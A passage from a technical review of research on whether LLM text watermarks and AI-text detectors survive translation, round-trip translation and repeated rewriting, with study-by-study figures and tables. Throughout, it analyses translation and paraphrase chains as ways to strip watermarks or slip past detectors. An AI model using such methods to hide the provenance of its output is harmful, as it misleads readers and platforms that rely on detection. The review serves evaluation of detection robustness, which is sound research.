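The style shifted in a consistent direction. Hedges such as "perhaps" became rarer, while evidential markers, which point to the basis for a claim, and factive markers such as "know", which present something as true, became more common. A tentative claim could therefore sound more certain after translation. The texts also became more formal. Formal degree adverbs replaced informal ones such as "really", and nouns like "decision" more often replaced verbs like "decide" (nominalisation). Active-voice verbs became less frequent. Passives that name the actor with "by" declined disproportionately,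 so the articles became vaguer about who did what.

If repeated translation shifts the style of every text in the same direction, authors should become harder to tell apart. The study measured linguistic markers but did not test whether a classifier could still identify a text's author. News articles are already fairly uniform in style, so the effect on personal writing could be larger. Some shifts depended on the translation model.

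Part of this drift probably comes from having a model rewrite the text, whatever the language. *Lost Before Translation* examined chains in which AI systems summarised and relayed information to each other. Texts that began with different levels of certainty and emotion converged on moderate confidence and a muted tone, and hedges again disappeared. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that translation chains also distort facts.

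*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) tested repeated rephrasing and round-trip translation and found that the text sometimes settled into a small set of recurring sentences and sometimes kept changing into new ones. The outcome depended partly on the starting sentence and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. This fits the theoretical argument that later round trips may do less damage than the first, although the wording a chain settles on may be the translator's rather than the author's.

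### Detectors that need no watermark

Detectors like Pangram use style to decide whether a machine wrote a text. Translation could mislead them by hiding signs of machine writing or by making human writing look machine-written.

*Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2024) is the largest test of the first problem. It tested ten ways of disguising machine-written text, including back-translation, against 37 detectors in 11 languages. Every method let some text evade detection in every language, but this is weak evidence because any success rate above zero counted. The differences between detectors are more informative. Multilingual detectors trained only on English examples were the least resistant to disguised text, so a detector's performance on English text is a poor guide to how well it handles disguised text in other languages.

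The benchmark is also from 2024, and detectors and translators have changed a lot since then. We can't tell from it how often a current commercial detector would catch a 2026 model's output after a round-trip translation, let alone after a chain of translations.

The second problem has had less attention. The data from *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection* could help, since the paper suggests using them to compare disguised human writing with disguised machine writing. Measuring the false positive rate for translated human text would require that sort of comparison, broken down by language and translator. Without that rate, it's hard to know what a positive result means for someone who wrote an essay in Polish and submitted it in English.

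Translated texts have distinctive features, known as translationese, even when the translation is good. Wein (2023) notes in *Human Raters Cannot Distinguish English Translations from Original English Texts* that automatic classifiers detect these features with high accuracy while people can't. A detector might plausibly mistake them for signs of AI writing, particularly if its training data contained few translations, but this is a possible mechanism rather than a measured error rate.

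If a language model translated an essay into English, it is also unclear what should count as a detector error. The model chose the English words, so a detector that flags the wording as machine-generated is correct. The result would be wrong only if someone took it to mean that the model had written the essay.

### Why style can survive when a watermark doesn't

Writing style and watermarks depend on different properties of a text, so the 91.5% reported by Caliskan and Greenstadt does not show that a watermark could also survive two or three translations.

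A style classifier mostly counts features across the whole text, such as how often an author uses "however". German has several ordinary equivalents, and many of them will be translated back as "however", perhaps in a different part of the sentence, so the count barely changes. Under KGW, though, each "however" loses its signal if the token before it changes, so a text can lose most of its watermark while keeping most of its author's habits.

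Many features that help identify an author carry little or no watermark. Sentence length carries none, and names carry very little. The watermark is strongest where the model had several good words to choose from, and a translator can easily choose differently in those places.

Another advantage of style classifiers is that they can learn from translated examples. An investigator who suspects that a text was translated into Spanish and back could translate every candidate's known writing the same way before comparing it with the text. Machine translators leave enough traces to make this realistic. Caliskan and Greenstadt could tell Google's output from Bing's about 91% of the time, and Day and colleagues identified the pivot language at least 90% of the time after one round trip and 97% after two. *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation* (2021) likewise describes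 translation as adding information to a text, because each engine produces its own patterns.

Training on more translations doesn't help a watermark detector find the hidden pattern, because the translator chose its words without the watermark key.

Attribution accuracy and watermark detection rates also measure performance on different tasks. An attribution program only has to score the true author above the other candidates, and in these studies the true author was always on the list. A watermark detector has no such list and must keep false positives rare, so 91.5% accuracy among 13 candidate authors doesn't correspond to any particular TPR@1%.

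The style results are most relevant to Unigram, because its fixed green list makes the watermark behave rather like an author's secret preference for half the vocabulary. Brennan and colleagues' vocabulary-based classifier held up better than the other two, which suggests that a fair number of the original words reappeared after translation. But the classifier may also have benefited from topic words that the author repeated across texts, and those need not carry much of a watermark.

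## Experiments that translate watermarked text into another language

In 2024, He and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether a statistical watermark survives translation. They gave 500 English prompts from web text to two open models, Baichuan-7B and Llama-2-7B, and had each write 200 tokens in English per prompt. Baichuan-7B officially supports Chinese and English, while Llama-2-7B officially supports only English. Each response carried one of three watermarks: KGW; SIR, modified to use a multilingual embedding model so that it could recognise the same context in different languages; or UW, an "unbiased" scheme that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. GPT-3.5 then translated the responses into Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

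He and colleagues compared each text's detection score before and after translation. One of their measures, relative error, is the average change in the score as a percentage of the original. If translation removed the signal, scores would scatter around zero and the relative error would be about 100%. For KGW it ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and language, which suggests that at most about 15% of the original strength remained. They also calculated the correlation between the two scores, which would be close to 1 if the most strongly marked texts stayed the most strongly marked. For KGW it averaged 0.05 with Baichuan and 0.10 with Llama-2. SIR's correlations averaged 0.28 and 0.21, but its relative errors still averaged 90% and 84%.

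French and German did not consistently preserve more of an English watermark than Chinese or Japanese, even though they share more words with English. With Baichuan, KGW's relative error was 98% for French and 87% for Chinese.

The second experiment used the pivot procedure. Baichuan responded in Chinese to English requests, writing 500 summaries and 500 answers to questions under each scheme. After translation into English, the AUC was 0.61 for KGW, 0.54 for UW and 0.67 for SIR. He and colleagues describe the KGW and UW results as close to random guessing. That is fair as a practical judgement, but the detector was still picking up some difference between marked and unmarked texts under both schemes, because with about 1,000 texts in each group, chance would rarely move an AUC more than 0.03 from 0.5.

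### Giving translations the same colour

He and colleagues point out that when a translator turns a green "house" into "maison", the detector will count "maison" as green only if two conditions hold. The two words must always share a colour, and the French version of the preceding passage must split the vocabulary in the same way as the English.

SIR with a multilingual embedding model roughly meets the second condition. X-SIR, developed by He and colleagues, extends it to meet the first condition as well. It uses semantic clustering, giving every token in a cluster the same bias so that the watermark treats words with the same meaning in different languages alike. X-SIR links two tokens if a bilingual dictionary lists them as translations of each other, and all tokens joined by a chain of links form one cluster. If the dictionary pairs "house" with French "maison" and with Spanish "casa",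 all three end up in one cluster, even without a French–Spanish entry.

With Baichuan, X-SIR worked well for Chinese and Japanese. Across direct translation into those languages and the pivot procedure, its AUC was on average 0.22 higher than SIR's. At a 10% false positive rate, it detected 45 more of every 100 watermarked texts. For French and German, the correlation improved but the relative error did not. He et al. attribute the difference to Baichuan's vocabulary, which covers Chinese and Japanese better. They acknowledge that X-SIR doesn't solve the problem, and note that the dictionary contains only whole words, so tokens that are word fragments match no entry and stay outside every cluster.

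### Seventeen target languages

Mohamed and Gubri tested whether clustering can be extended to more languages. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they added dictionaries for 17 languages to the clusters, then watermarked 500 English texts and translated them into those languages with Google Translate. They also built X-KGW, which applies clustering to KGW by using a hash of the preceding token to decide which clusters are green. X-KGW meets only the first of He and colleagues' two conditions, because translation replaces the preceding token and so changes which clusters are green.

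The table gives AUC and then TPR@1% for Aya-23 8B. Averaging the results for individual languages gives the group figures for KGW.

| Target language | KGW | X-SIR | X-KGW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-resource (average of 5) | 0.732 / 0.226 | 0.786 / 0.158 | 0.792 / 0.311 |
| Medium-resource (average of 6) | 0.694 / 0.187 | 0.721 / 0.126 | 0.753 / 0.260 |
| Low-resource (average of 6) | 0.673 / 0.152 | 0.689 / 0.109 | 0.739 / 0.224 |
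| French | 0.746 / 0.224 | 0.791 / 0.149 | 0.787 / 0.280 |
| Tamil | 0.575 / 0.082 | 0.560 / 0.049 | 0.737 / 0.172 |

"Resource" here refers to dictionaries, not speakers. The high-resource languages (French, German, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese) have dictionaries linking them to several other languages. The rest have dictionaries linking them only to English, and Mohamed and Gubri call a language low-resource if that dictionary is small. The low-resource languages include Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers.

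X-SIR was designed to survive translation better than plain KGW. It had a higher AUC in 14 of the 17 languages, but its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate (TPR@1%) was lower in all 17. The comparison isn't clean because the X-SIR runs added a bias of 1 to the favoured tokens and the KGW runs added 2. X-KGW used the same bias as KGW and did better on both measures in every language, though it still missed about two thirds or more of the watermarked texts.

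Mohamed and Gubri also checked how much X-SIR depends on having a language in its clusters. They took the five languages that He and colleagues had used, removed one at a time, and tested translation into the missing language. Including the language raised the AUC by only 0.01 on average with Aya. With the smaller LLaMA-3.2 1B, it lowered the AUC by about 0.03. Detection was better without the language in 7 of 16 cases for Aya and 10 of 16 for LLaMA. These results are hard to reconcile with the large gains that He and colleagues saw on Baichuan, and they suggest that those gains depended heavily on the model.

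### Too few whole words

Mohamed and Gubri trace the failure of clustering to tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer's vocabulary has limited space, which is usually filled with the character sequences that occur most often in its training data. Common English words get a token each, while a Hebrew or Tamil word is usually split into several. Only 0.13% of the Hebrew words in the dictionaries appear as whole tokens. The share is low for every language because dictionaries contain many rare words, but Hebrew's is the lowest. A dictionary can't link "house" to a Hebrew word that isn't in the vocabulary, so the cluster never forms. Across three models, languages with more whole-word tokens tended to have higher AUCs.

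This explains X-SIR's poor results, but not the whole pattern. Plain KGW has no clusters to lose, yet its average AUC also falls from 0.732 in the high-resource languages to 0.673 in the low-resource ones. X-KGW's biggest gain over KGW was, unexpectedly, in Tamil, which has one of the lowest shares of whole-word tokens. Mohamed and Gubri note that X-KGW would become ordinary KGW in a language with no whole-word tokens, so its advantage should be small where clusters are rare. Some of the gain probably comes from differences unrelated to clustering. For example, X-KGW hashes only one preceding token, while the KGW setting they used normally hashes several.

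### When one token fills a fifth of the text

Splitting words into fragments also distorts the z-score. The formula treats the expected fraction of green-list tokens in unmarked text as γ, which was 25% in Mohamed and Gubri's KGW runs. This is reasonable when a text uses many different tokens, but in some scripts the tokenizer splits single characters into parts, and the same part recurs in many characters. Under the Llama 3 tokenizer, one token made up 21.5% of their Tamil texts.

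In an unmarked Tamil text of 200 tokens, 43 might be the same token, a fragment of a letter. The other 157 contribute about 39 green tokens. If the key colours the common token green, the count is 82 instead of the expected 50, and z is 5.3, above the usual threshold of 4. If the key colours it red, the count is 39 and z is −1.8. A human-written text could therefore be flagged as watermarked because of how the key coloured one token.

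This calculation applies directly to a fixed green list like Unigram's. KGW changes its list with the context, so a common token is green in some places and red in others, and the errors partly cancel. Some error remains because common tokens tend to have the same few neighbours. STEAM, the detector Mohamed and Gubri propose, corrects for this by replacing γ with the actual green rate measured on 500 human-written texts in each language.

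### Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian

Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence of this distortion in *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations*. Before translating any text, they measured how often detectors flagged unwatermarked text at a threshold of z = 4, where theory predicts almost no false positives. The Unigram detector flagged 1.0% of English texts, 3.0% of Arabic, 4.6% of Indonesian and 12.4% of Chinese, while the KGW detector never flagged more than 0.6%.

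Their main interest was in people who remove a watermark without meaning to. A student might take a course with English materials but write answers in Arabic, or an editor might adapt an English post for local readers. They tested KGW, Unigram, EXP and X-SIR, using one model for Arabic and another family for Chinese and Indonesian, with English texts from both. The translator was OPUS-MT, a set of open models. Every scheme had an AUC of at least 0.99 before translation. Afterwards the AUCs were:

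| Translation | KGW | Unigram | EXP | X-SIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Arabic | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| English to Chinese | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| English to Indonesian | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Arabic to English | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Chinese to English | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Indonesian to English | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The paper prints the same curves for KGW, Unigram and EXP twice, once as translation alone and once as translation followed by paraphrasing, so it isn't clear which procedure produced them. X-SIR has separate results for the two, and the table shows those for translation alone. Each curve is based on 100 generations, few enough that chance can move an AUC by about 0.08 in either direction, so the differences between languages within the KGW or EXP column mean little.

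Unigram's 0.77 for Indonesian is large enough to be a real effect. A plausible reason is that Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so names and loanwords can pass through translation unchanged and keep their green or red label under Unigram's fixed list. Chinese shares far fewer tokens with English, and Unigram often flagged unwatermarked Chinese text, so its 0.77 for Chinese may owe more to skewed token frequencies than to a surviving watermark.

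Al Ghanim and colleagues also found that X-SIR misses some non-English words even when the tokenizer's vocabulary contains them whole. X-SIR matches dictionary words to tokens by comparing strings, but some tokenizers store non-English tokens in an encoded form that doesn't look like the word. The clusters therefore end up mostly English, which partly explains X-SIR's weakness. Better matching could fix this part of the problem, but words that have no token of their own would need a different vocabulary or a different method.

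### Why the results for plain KGW disagree

The studies' results differ less than their descriptions suggest. He and colleagues describe an AUC of 0.61 as near random, and Al Ghanim and colleagues report AUCs of 0.55 to 0.61. Mohamed and Gubri's results for Aya range from 0.575 in Tamil to 0.767 in Dutch. The lower end of that range overlaps with the other two studies' results, but the upper end needs explaining.

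Watermark settings are an unlikely explanation. Mohamed and Gubri used the same green share (25%), bias (2) and type of hash as He and colleagues. Al Ghanim and colleagues hashed only one preceding token, which should have made the watermark easier to recover after translation, yet their AUCs were among the lowest.

The model clearly affects detection. When Mohamed and Gubri replaced Aya with LLaMA-3.2 1B and kept the translator and watermark the same, KGW's AUC for French fell from 0.746 to 0.655. The type of text could also affect detection. The 0.61 reported by He and colleagues comes from summaries and answers, which leave a model less freedom than open-ended web text. In Al Ghanim and colleagues' tests on untranslated English, KGW crossed the z = 4 threshold in 99.8% of news continuations but only 85.4% of answers to questions. The three studies also used different translators, and none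 of these comparisons isolates the translator's effect.

Even so, 0.746 is surprisingly high for French. If marked and unmarked scores follow bell curves of equal width, the translated marked texts scored about 0.9 standard deviations above the unmarked ones. The survival model predicted a gap of only about 0.3 for a fixed list after direct translation, and almost no gap for a scheme that hashes several tokens. Something other than intact runs of tokens must be raising the scores.

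Some of the detection scores may reflect the language of the text rather than the watermark. An AUC compares marked texts with unmarked ones fairly only if both groups are in the same language. If the unmarked texts stay in English while the marked ones are translated into French, any difference in how often the two languages use green-list tokens will look like a watermark. The LLaMA-3.2 1B results suggest that this kind of effect can be large. Plain KGW had an AUC of 0.495 in Hebrew and 0.877 in Tamil. It is hard to see why an English watermark would survive translation into Tamil far better than translation into French, but a single token that makes up a fifth of the text could easily produce such a result. X-SIR had a similar outlier on the same model, with a TPR@1% of 0.509 in Bengali compared with 0.085 in French.

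A minority of unusual texts may also be raising the average. If the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked texts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.746 would imply a TPR@1% of about 8%. Mohamed and Gubri measured 22% for French, so some texts must have scored much higher than the rest. Those texts may have contained passages the translator left in English, or repeated phrases, which inflate the count unless the detector ignores repeats.

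Scoring the same translations with several wrong keys would help settle the question. If the AUC stayed near 0.75, the detector would be responding to the language or to repetition, but if it dropped to 0.5, some of the watermark would have survived. Until someone publishes that check, the figures around 0.6 are probably a better guide than those above 0.7 to how much of a KGW watermark remains after direct translation.

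### Which languages lose most

In these studies, plain KGW did not survive translation well enough for everyday use in any language. The best result with Aya was for Dutch, where the detector missed 71% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate. The loss therefore seems to occur across languages, at least for schemes that depend on exact tokens, and languages differ mainly in how little of the watermark remains. However, the evidence comes from open models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and providers' current models may have vocabularies better suited to these languages.

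Mohamed and Gubri tested X-SIR and X-KGW on three models, and high-resource languages did best on all three. Medium-resource languages did not consistently do better than low-resource ones. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, X-KGW had an average AUC of 0.68 in medium-resource languages and 0.70 in low-resource ones. On LLaMAX3-8B, a model built to cover more than 100 languages, both groups averaged 0.80. X-KGW's lowest AUC on every model was in Japanese, which has plenty of written text. The amount of text or dictionary data in a language is therefore only a rough guide to how well a watermark will survive translation.

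The direction of translation also seems to matter for X-SIR. *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Al Ghanim study, concluded that detection works better when the final text is in English. The published version instead emphasises the advantage of starting in English, partly because of tests that include a translation back. For direct translation, Mohamed and Gubri's larger data set supports the earlier conclusion. In 16 of the 17 languages, X-SIR's AUC was higher when Aya wrote in that language and Google Translate translated the text into English than when the text was translated out of English. For Tamil, the AUC was 0.819 into English and 0.560 out of it.

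This leaves readers of languages like Tamil and Bengali with the least protection. A model's English text can reach them in translation with almost no detectable watermark, and Mohamed and Gubri point out that moderation tools are often weaker in such languages too. None of the three studies translated watermarked text into languages with even less training data, such as Yoruba or Quechua, so how well watermarks survive translation into those languages is unknown.

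Writers in these languages face the opposite risk, a false positive. A provider that sets its threshold on English text and applies it everywhere could wrongly flag far more people than it intends. Unigram's 12.4% false positive rate on Chinese shows that this can happen even in a language with a vast amount of digital text.

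## Experiments that translate watermarked text and bring it back

In theory, a round trip should leave more of a watermark than a direct translation does. In tests since 2023, detectors have caught between 9% and 93% of watermarked texts after a round trip. The rate depends on the translator and the detection threshold as well as the watermark scheme.

### Early tests through French and Russian

One of the earliest tests, in *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (2023), translated English text into Chinese and back, and Chinese text into English and back. When half of each text was translated this way, the detector's F1 score stayed above 0.75. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 in a test with equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts.

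Kuditipudi and colleagues had OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B continue news-like passages, then translated the whole continuations into French or Russian and back. They compared the EXP and EXP-edit watermarks with KGW, using a window of one for KGW. After French, EXP did about as well as EXP-edit, which suggests that stretches of the original came back intact. After Russian, only EXP-edit remained reliably detectable at a 5% false positive rate, and it needed about 50 tokens.

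Because EXP's key doesn't depend on neighbouring tokens, a word that survives translation can keep its signal even if its neighbours change. In the survival model, EXP therefore behaves more like a fixed green list than like a scheme with a window. But a single added word shifts every later word out of alignment with the key, and only EXP-edit can realign them.

The ranking reversed on Alpaca-7B, the model tuned to follow instructions. Kuditipudi and colleagues collected 200 responses of up to 200 tokens, and KGW was easier to detect than EXP-edit both before and after translation. Alpaca's wording is predictable. Its average token weight (1 minus the probability the model gave the token) was 0.28, compared with 0.59 for LLaMA-7B and 0.67 for OPT-1.3B. EXP-edit can only use the randomness already present in the model's word choices, whereas KGW creates some of its own signal by pushing the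 model towards less likely words, which lowers the quality of the text. Chatbots are also tuned to follow instructions, so the Alpaca result is probably the better guide to their answers.

Kuditipudi and colleagues inspected a few examples but did not otherwise check whether the translations kept the original meaning. In the health-policy passage they print, the translator dropped a sentence when translating into French. Someone who noticed the omission would probably not publish the text, so the results may overstate how much a usable translation weakens the watermark.

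### A watermark with error correction

Chao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes*, report that their watermark, RBC, is robust to translation as well as to edits and deletions. It generates text as follows:

1. Assign every token in the vocabulary its own string of bits, typically 16 to 18 of them.
2. Take the bits of the preceding tokens and scramble them with a secret string to get a short message.
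3. Encode the message with an error-correcting code to get a longer codeword.
4. Generate the bits of the next tokens so that they tend to match the codeword, without changing the model's probabilities.

If the model gives the next bit a probability q of being 1, the bit matches the codeword with probability 1 − |1/2 − q|. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 always matches. If one value has a probability of 90%, the bit matches 60% of the time, and if one value is certain, it matches half the time, which is no better than chance. The detector decodes each block of bits and counts how many bits of the recovered message agree with the tokens just before that block.

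The error correction mainly repairs mismatches from step 4, where the model's probabilities favoured one bit value too strongly for the codeword to change it. Whether it can also correct the changes made by translation is less clear. Replacing a word changes about half the bits of each token in it, and the message also depends on the tokens before the block. RBC therefore still seems to need neighbouring tokens to remain unchanged, much as KGW does. Its advantage after translation may come mostly from starting with a stronger signal. Chao and colleagues found that RBC needs fewer tokens for detection than earlier schemes that leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

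### SynthID-Text

The best evidence on a watermark in commercial use comes from Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*. They used Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B to generate 200 watermarked texts of 200 tokens each, with 200 human-written texts as controls. They then translated the watermarked texts into French, Italian, Chinese or Japanese and back into English with a small open translation model. Before translation, the detector made no errors. Afterwards, it detected between 67.5% and 76% of the watermarked texts, depending on the language, and wrongly flagged between 3% and 22.5% of the controls.

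Han and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language to get the highest F1, which is why the false positive rates vary so much. If we assume bell curves of equal width, the results correspond to a TPR@1% of between 13% and 55%. These are rough estimates, since a false positive rate of 3% means just six texts. Even the lower end is well above the 2% that the survival model gave for a scheme with a window of four. That calculation assumed a fairly weak watermark and scattered changes. SynthID-Text probably started with a much stronger signal here, because a small model continuing web text has a lot of freedom in its wording. The translator also probably returned some passages nearly word for word.

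Han and colleagues conclude that back-translation did more damage than the other changes they tried, including paraphrasing and synonym replacement. The comparison with synonyms is doubtful. The detector still caught 82% of marked texts with up to 70% of words replaced, which is hard to believe of a scheme that needs five intact tokens in a row. Their procedure hid a word and used a language model to predict the likeliest replacement, which will often have been the original word. *Vaporizer* (2026) also conflicts with their conclusion, finding translation the least effective of the changes it tested on SynthID.

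Han and colleagues also built SynGuard, which combines SynthID-Text with the meaning-based scoring of SIR. After a round trip with the same small translator, the detector caught 68–83% of SynGuard texts, with false positive rates of 7–13%. With Google Translate, it caught 90–93%, which corresponds to a TPR@1% of about 73–90% by the bell-curve estimate.

### Bangla

Most of these experiments start from English. In *BanglaLorica*, Tariqul, Milkan and colleagues (2026) tested Bangla, which has more than 280 million speakers. They gave 500 prompts to a version of Llama 3 8B tuned for Bangla and generated texts of 100, 150 and 200 tokens. A specialised Bangla-English model then translated each text into English and back. Detection of the KGW watermark fell from 88.5% to 9%, and detection of the EXP watermark from 91.2% to 13%.

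The EXP in this study differs from the scheme Kuditipudi and colleagues tested under that name. Like Aaronson's scheme, it seeds its random numbers from earlier text, here the four preceding tokens. It also has no step for realigning text after insertions. The 13% result is therefore weak evidence of how EXP-edit would perform in Bangla.

Both detectors also used very strict thresholds, with KGW requiring a z-score above 4. Under the survival model, a fall in the detection rate from 88.5% to 9% at that threshold implies that the expected z-score fell from 5.2 to 2.7, so about half the signal would have survived. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would then catch around 60% of the texts. That estimate is probably too high, because Tariqul and colleagues report that the scores of marked and unmarked texts overlapped heavily after translation. A few strongly marked texts may account for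 most of the 9%. Still, the reported collapse is partly due to the choice of threshold, and the Bangla figures aren't directly comparable with those for SynthID-Text.

| Study | Watermark | Tokens | Pivot language | Detected before | Detected after | False positive rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Han and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 200 | French, Italian, Chinese or Japanese | 100% | 67.5–76% | 3–22.5% |
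| Han and colleagues | SynGuard, small translator | 200 | The same four or German | 99.5% | 68–83% | 7–13% |
| Han and colleagues | SynGuard, Google Translate | 200 | The same four or German | 99.5% | 90–93% | 1–7% |
| Tariqul and colleagues | KGW | 100–200 | English | 88.5% | 9% | 0.003% in theory |
| Tariqul and colleagues | EXP with a window of four | 100–200 | English | 91.2% | 13% | 0.01% in theory |

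Tariqul and colleagues then added a second watermark using a method called Waterfall, which paraphrases the finished text several ways and keeps a version that has a strong Waterfall mark and a similar meaning. With both marks in place, detection after the round trip rose to 40–50%. This test covered only texts of 100 tokens, and the extra paraphrase made the meaning somewhat less accurate. The study's measures also don't include a false positive rate for the combination, which matters because flagging a text when either detector finds a mark raises the risk of accusing an innocent writer.

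### Whether longer texts help

In these experiments, longer texts didn't seem to make up for the signal weakened by translation, although in theory they should as long as translation leaves a constant share of it. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that after translation through Russian, KGW and EXP gained nothing from longer texts and sometimes did worse. Tariqul and colleagues found that going from 100 to 200 tokens didn't restore detection.

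The Bangla result fits the theory better than it first appears. Doubling a text's length raises its expected z-score by only about 40%, and under the survival model, detection after one round trip with a window of one takes about 1,100 tokens. Tariqul and colleagues tested only much shorter texts.

With EXP, one word added near the beginning can turn most of the extra text into noise, but that can't explain why KGW fails to improve on longer passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that longer passages may be more ambiguous to translate. Dropped sentences, like the one in their example, would have a similar effect.

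*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It adapts KGW to diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. The study translated English text into Chinese and back with a small language model, and measured TPR@1% at different text lengths. According to the summary in *Chainwash* (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, 2026), translation made the watermark harder to detect, but a long enough text could make up for the loss.

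So far, EXP-edit has the best evidence of surviving a round trip in a short text, but only when the model writes freely and a 5% false positive rate is acceptable. SynthID-Text leaves a measurable signal in 200 tokens, but its error rates would make it a poor basis for accusing anyone. SynGuard did well with Google Translate, but the only tests here are by its developers, who used small models that weren't tuned to follow instructions. A few hundred tokens are probably too few to detect KGW with a short window at a strict threshold.

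### What happens after more than two translations

Every experiment in the table stops after two translations, one into another language and one back. Tariqul and colleagues leave multi-hop translation to future work. The literature on watermarks and translation is small. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) cites three studies in its review of whether watermarks survive translation and related changes. Claims that a watermark survives or fails after a longer chain of translations therefore rest mostly on other kinds of evidence.

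The closest substitute is repeated rewriting within one language. Ameen and colleagues generated 1,605 texts of about 300 tokens with the diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct, using the watermark from *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* at a slightly weaker setting. Other language models, without access to the key, then rewrote each text up to five times in a row. A quarter of the vocabulary was green, so unmarked text should have about 25% green tokens.

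| Number of rewrites | Average share of green tokens | Share of the original excess left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 28.2% | 26% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 15% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 14% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 14% |

At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 87.9% of the original texts. After one rewrite, it caught between 14% and 41%, depending on the model and the style of rewriting. After five, the average was in the low teens. The 4.86% in the paper's abstract comes from the settings that lowered detection the most, and is about the 5% that the detector would flag by chance.

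The first rewrite removed most of the excess. If each later rewrite had removed the same proportion of what was left, only about 0.1% of the excess would remain after five rewrites, but 14% did. Theory predicts this levelling-off when some words are much more likely than others to survive rewriting. It could also be partly an artefact, because Ameen and colleagues compared the rewritten texts with the theoretical green share of 25%, and unmarked text rewritten by the same models might have a slightly different share. If that share were 26%, more than half of the remaining excess would not come from the watermark.

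A chain of translations could do more or less damage than these chains of rewrites. Some of the rewriting instructions asked for substantially different wording, whereas a translator has no particular reason to avoid the original words. But each chain of rewrites used the same instruction, model and language throughout, so the text may have stabilized sooner than it would in a chain through several languages. *Cross-Lingual Summarization as a Black-Box Watermark Removal Attack* (2025) concerns a more drastic change, condensing the text as well as translating it.

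### How much an extra language changes the words

*Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation* (Kopanov and Atanasova, 2026) provides better evidence on the translations themselves, though it tested no watermarks. Kopanov and Atanasova took 200 machine-written English passages of 200–250 words through Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, one or two languages at a time. Each passage made ten complete round trips, for a total of 80,000 translations. The translators were Google Translate and three language models (4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano), but only Google Translate and 4o-mini covered every combination of languages.

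They also counted how many pairs of adjacent words the original and the translated version had in common. This is close to the quantity used in the survival model, because KGW with a window of one depends on such pairs. After one round trip through Bulgarian, the four systems kept between 54% and 74% of the pairs in one half of the passages. In the running example of a 200-token text with a z-score of 5.66, those rates would give a TPR@1% of 77–97%, far higher than the 26% calculated earlier with an assumed survival rate.

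Those figures probably overstate how much of a real watermark would survive. Many of the shared pairs will be common ones like "of the", where the model had little choice and the watermark left little signal. Some pairs may also be fragments of a single word, which tend to survive together. Even so, the result suggests that good translators preserve more than the earlier example implied, at least between English and Bulgarian.

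Adding a second language did only modest extra damage when 4o-mini was the translator. Kopanov and Atanasova also measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many runs of one to four words two texts share. A fair test of the extra language compares each two-language trip with whichever of its languages did more damage alone. After a single trip through both languages, 4o-mini's BLEU was 0–0.07 lower than its single-language scores of 0.54–0.62. Google Translate's was 0.05–0.10 lower than its single-language scores of 0.36–0.42.

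The first round trip changed the text more than later ones did, though not for every system. With 4o-mini, the share of word pairs kept fell only from 74% after the first trip through Bulgarian to 69% after the tenth. Google Translate soon reached wording that further trips left unchanged, much like the recurring sentences found in earlier work on repeated rephrasing. The other two language models kept introducing new wording, and their overlap fell by 20–25%.

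### The cost in meaning

A chain that removes a watermark is of limited use if it also ruins the text. Kopanov and Atanasova measured meaning with xCOMET, a program trained on human judgements of translation errors. It scores a perfect match close to 1. After ten trips, 4o-mini averaged 0.53 across all routes and Google Translate 0.22. With Google Translate, a second pivot language always significantly increased the loss of meaning. With the language models, it had little effect, and in one comparison the score was slightly higher with it. For 4o-mini, nearly all the loss happened on the first trip. Its score on one set of passages was 0.639 after one trip through Bulgarian and 0.640 after ten.

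The scores are low partly because xCOMET, as Kopanov and Atanasova found, penalises acceptable paraphrases and treats formatting symbols in this kind of text as serious errors. It can also be too lenient, particularly with legal texts, where a small change of term may alter the meaning. The differences between translators are therefore more informative than the absolute values, and a score between 0.40 and 0.55, which Kopanov and Atanasova label "poor", doesn't mean that a text was useless.

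Some passages did lose meaning. Google Translate, for example, reduced the main clause of a property agreement to unintelligible repetition. News reports lost the most meaning under every system, probably because they contain so many names, dates and factual claims. Language models wrote all the passages, so human writing might lose more or less meaning.

These results also cast doubt on the conclusion in *Chainwash* that the meaning of the texts largely survived five rewrites. Ameen and colleagues based this on an average similarity of about 0.86 between the rewritten texts and the originals, which they measured by comparing sentence embeddings. But the embeddings of two texts can be similar because the texts are about the same subject, even if they make different claims. Kopanov and Atanasova used a similar measure, and it averaged 0.85 even for the set of translations with almost the lowest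 xCOMET score, 0.135.

### Whether better translators preserve the watermark

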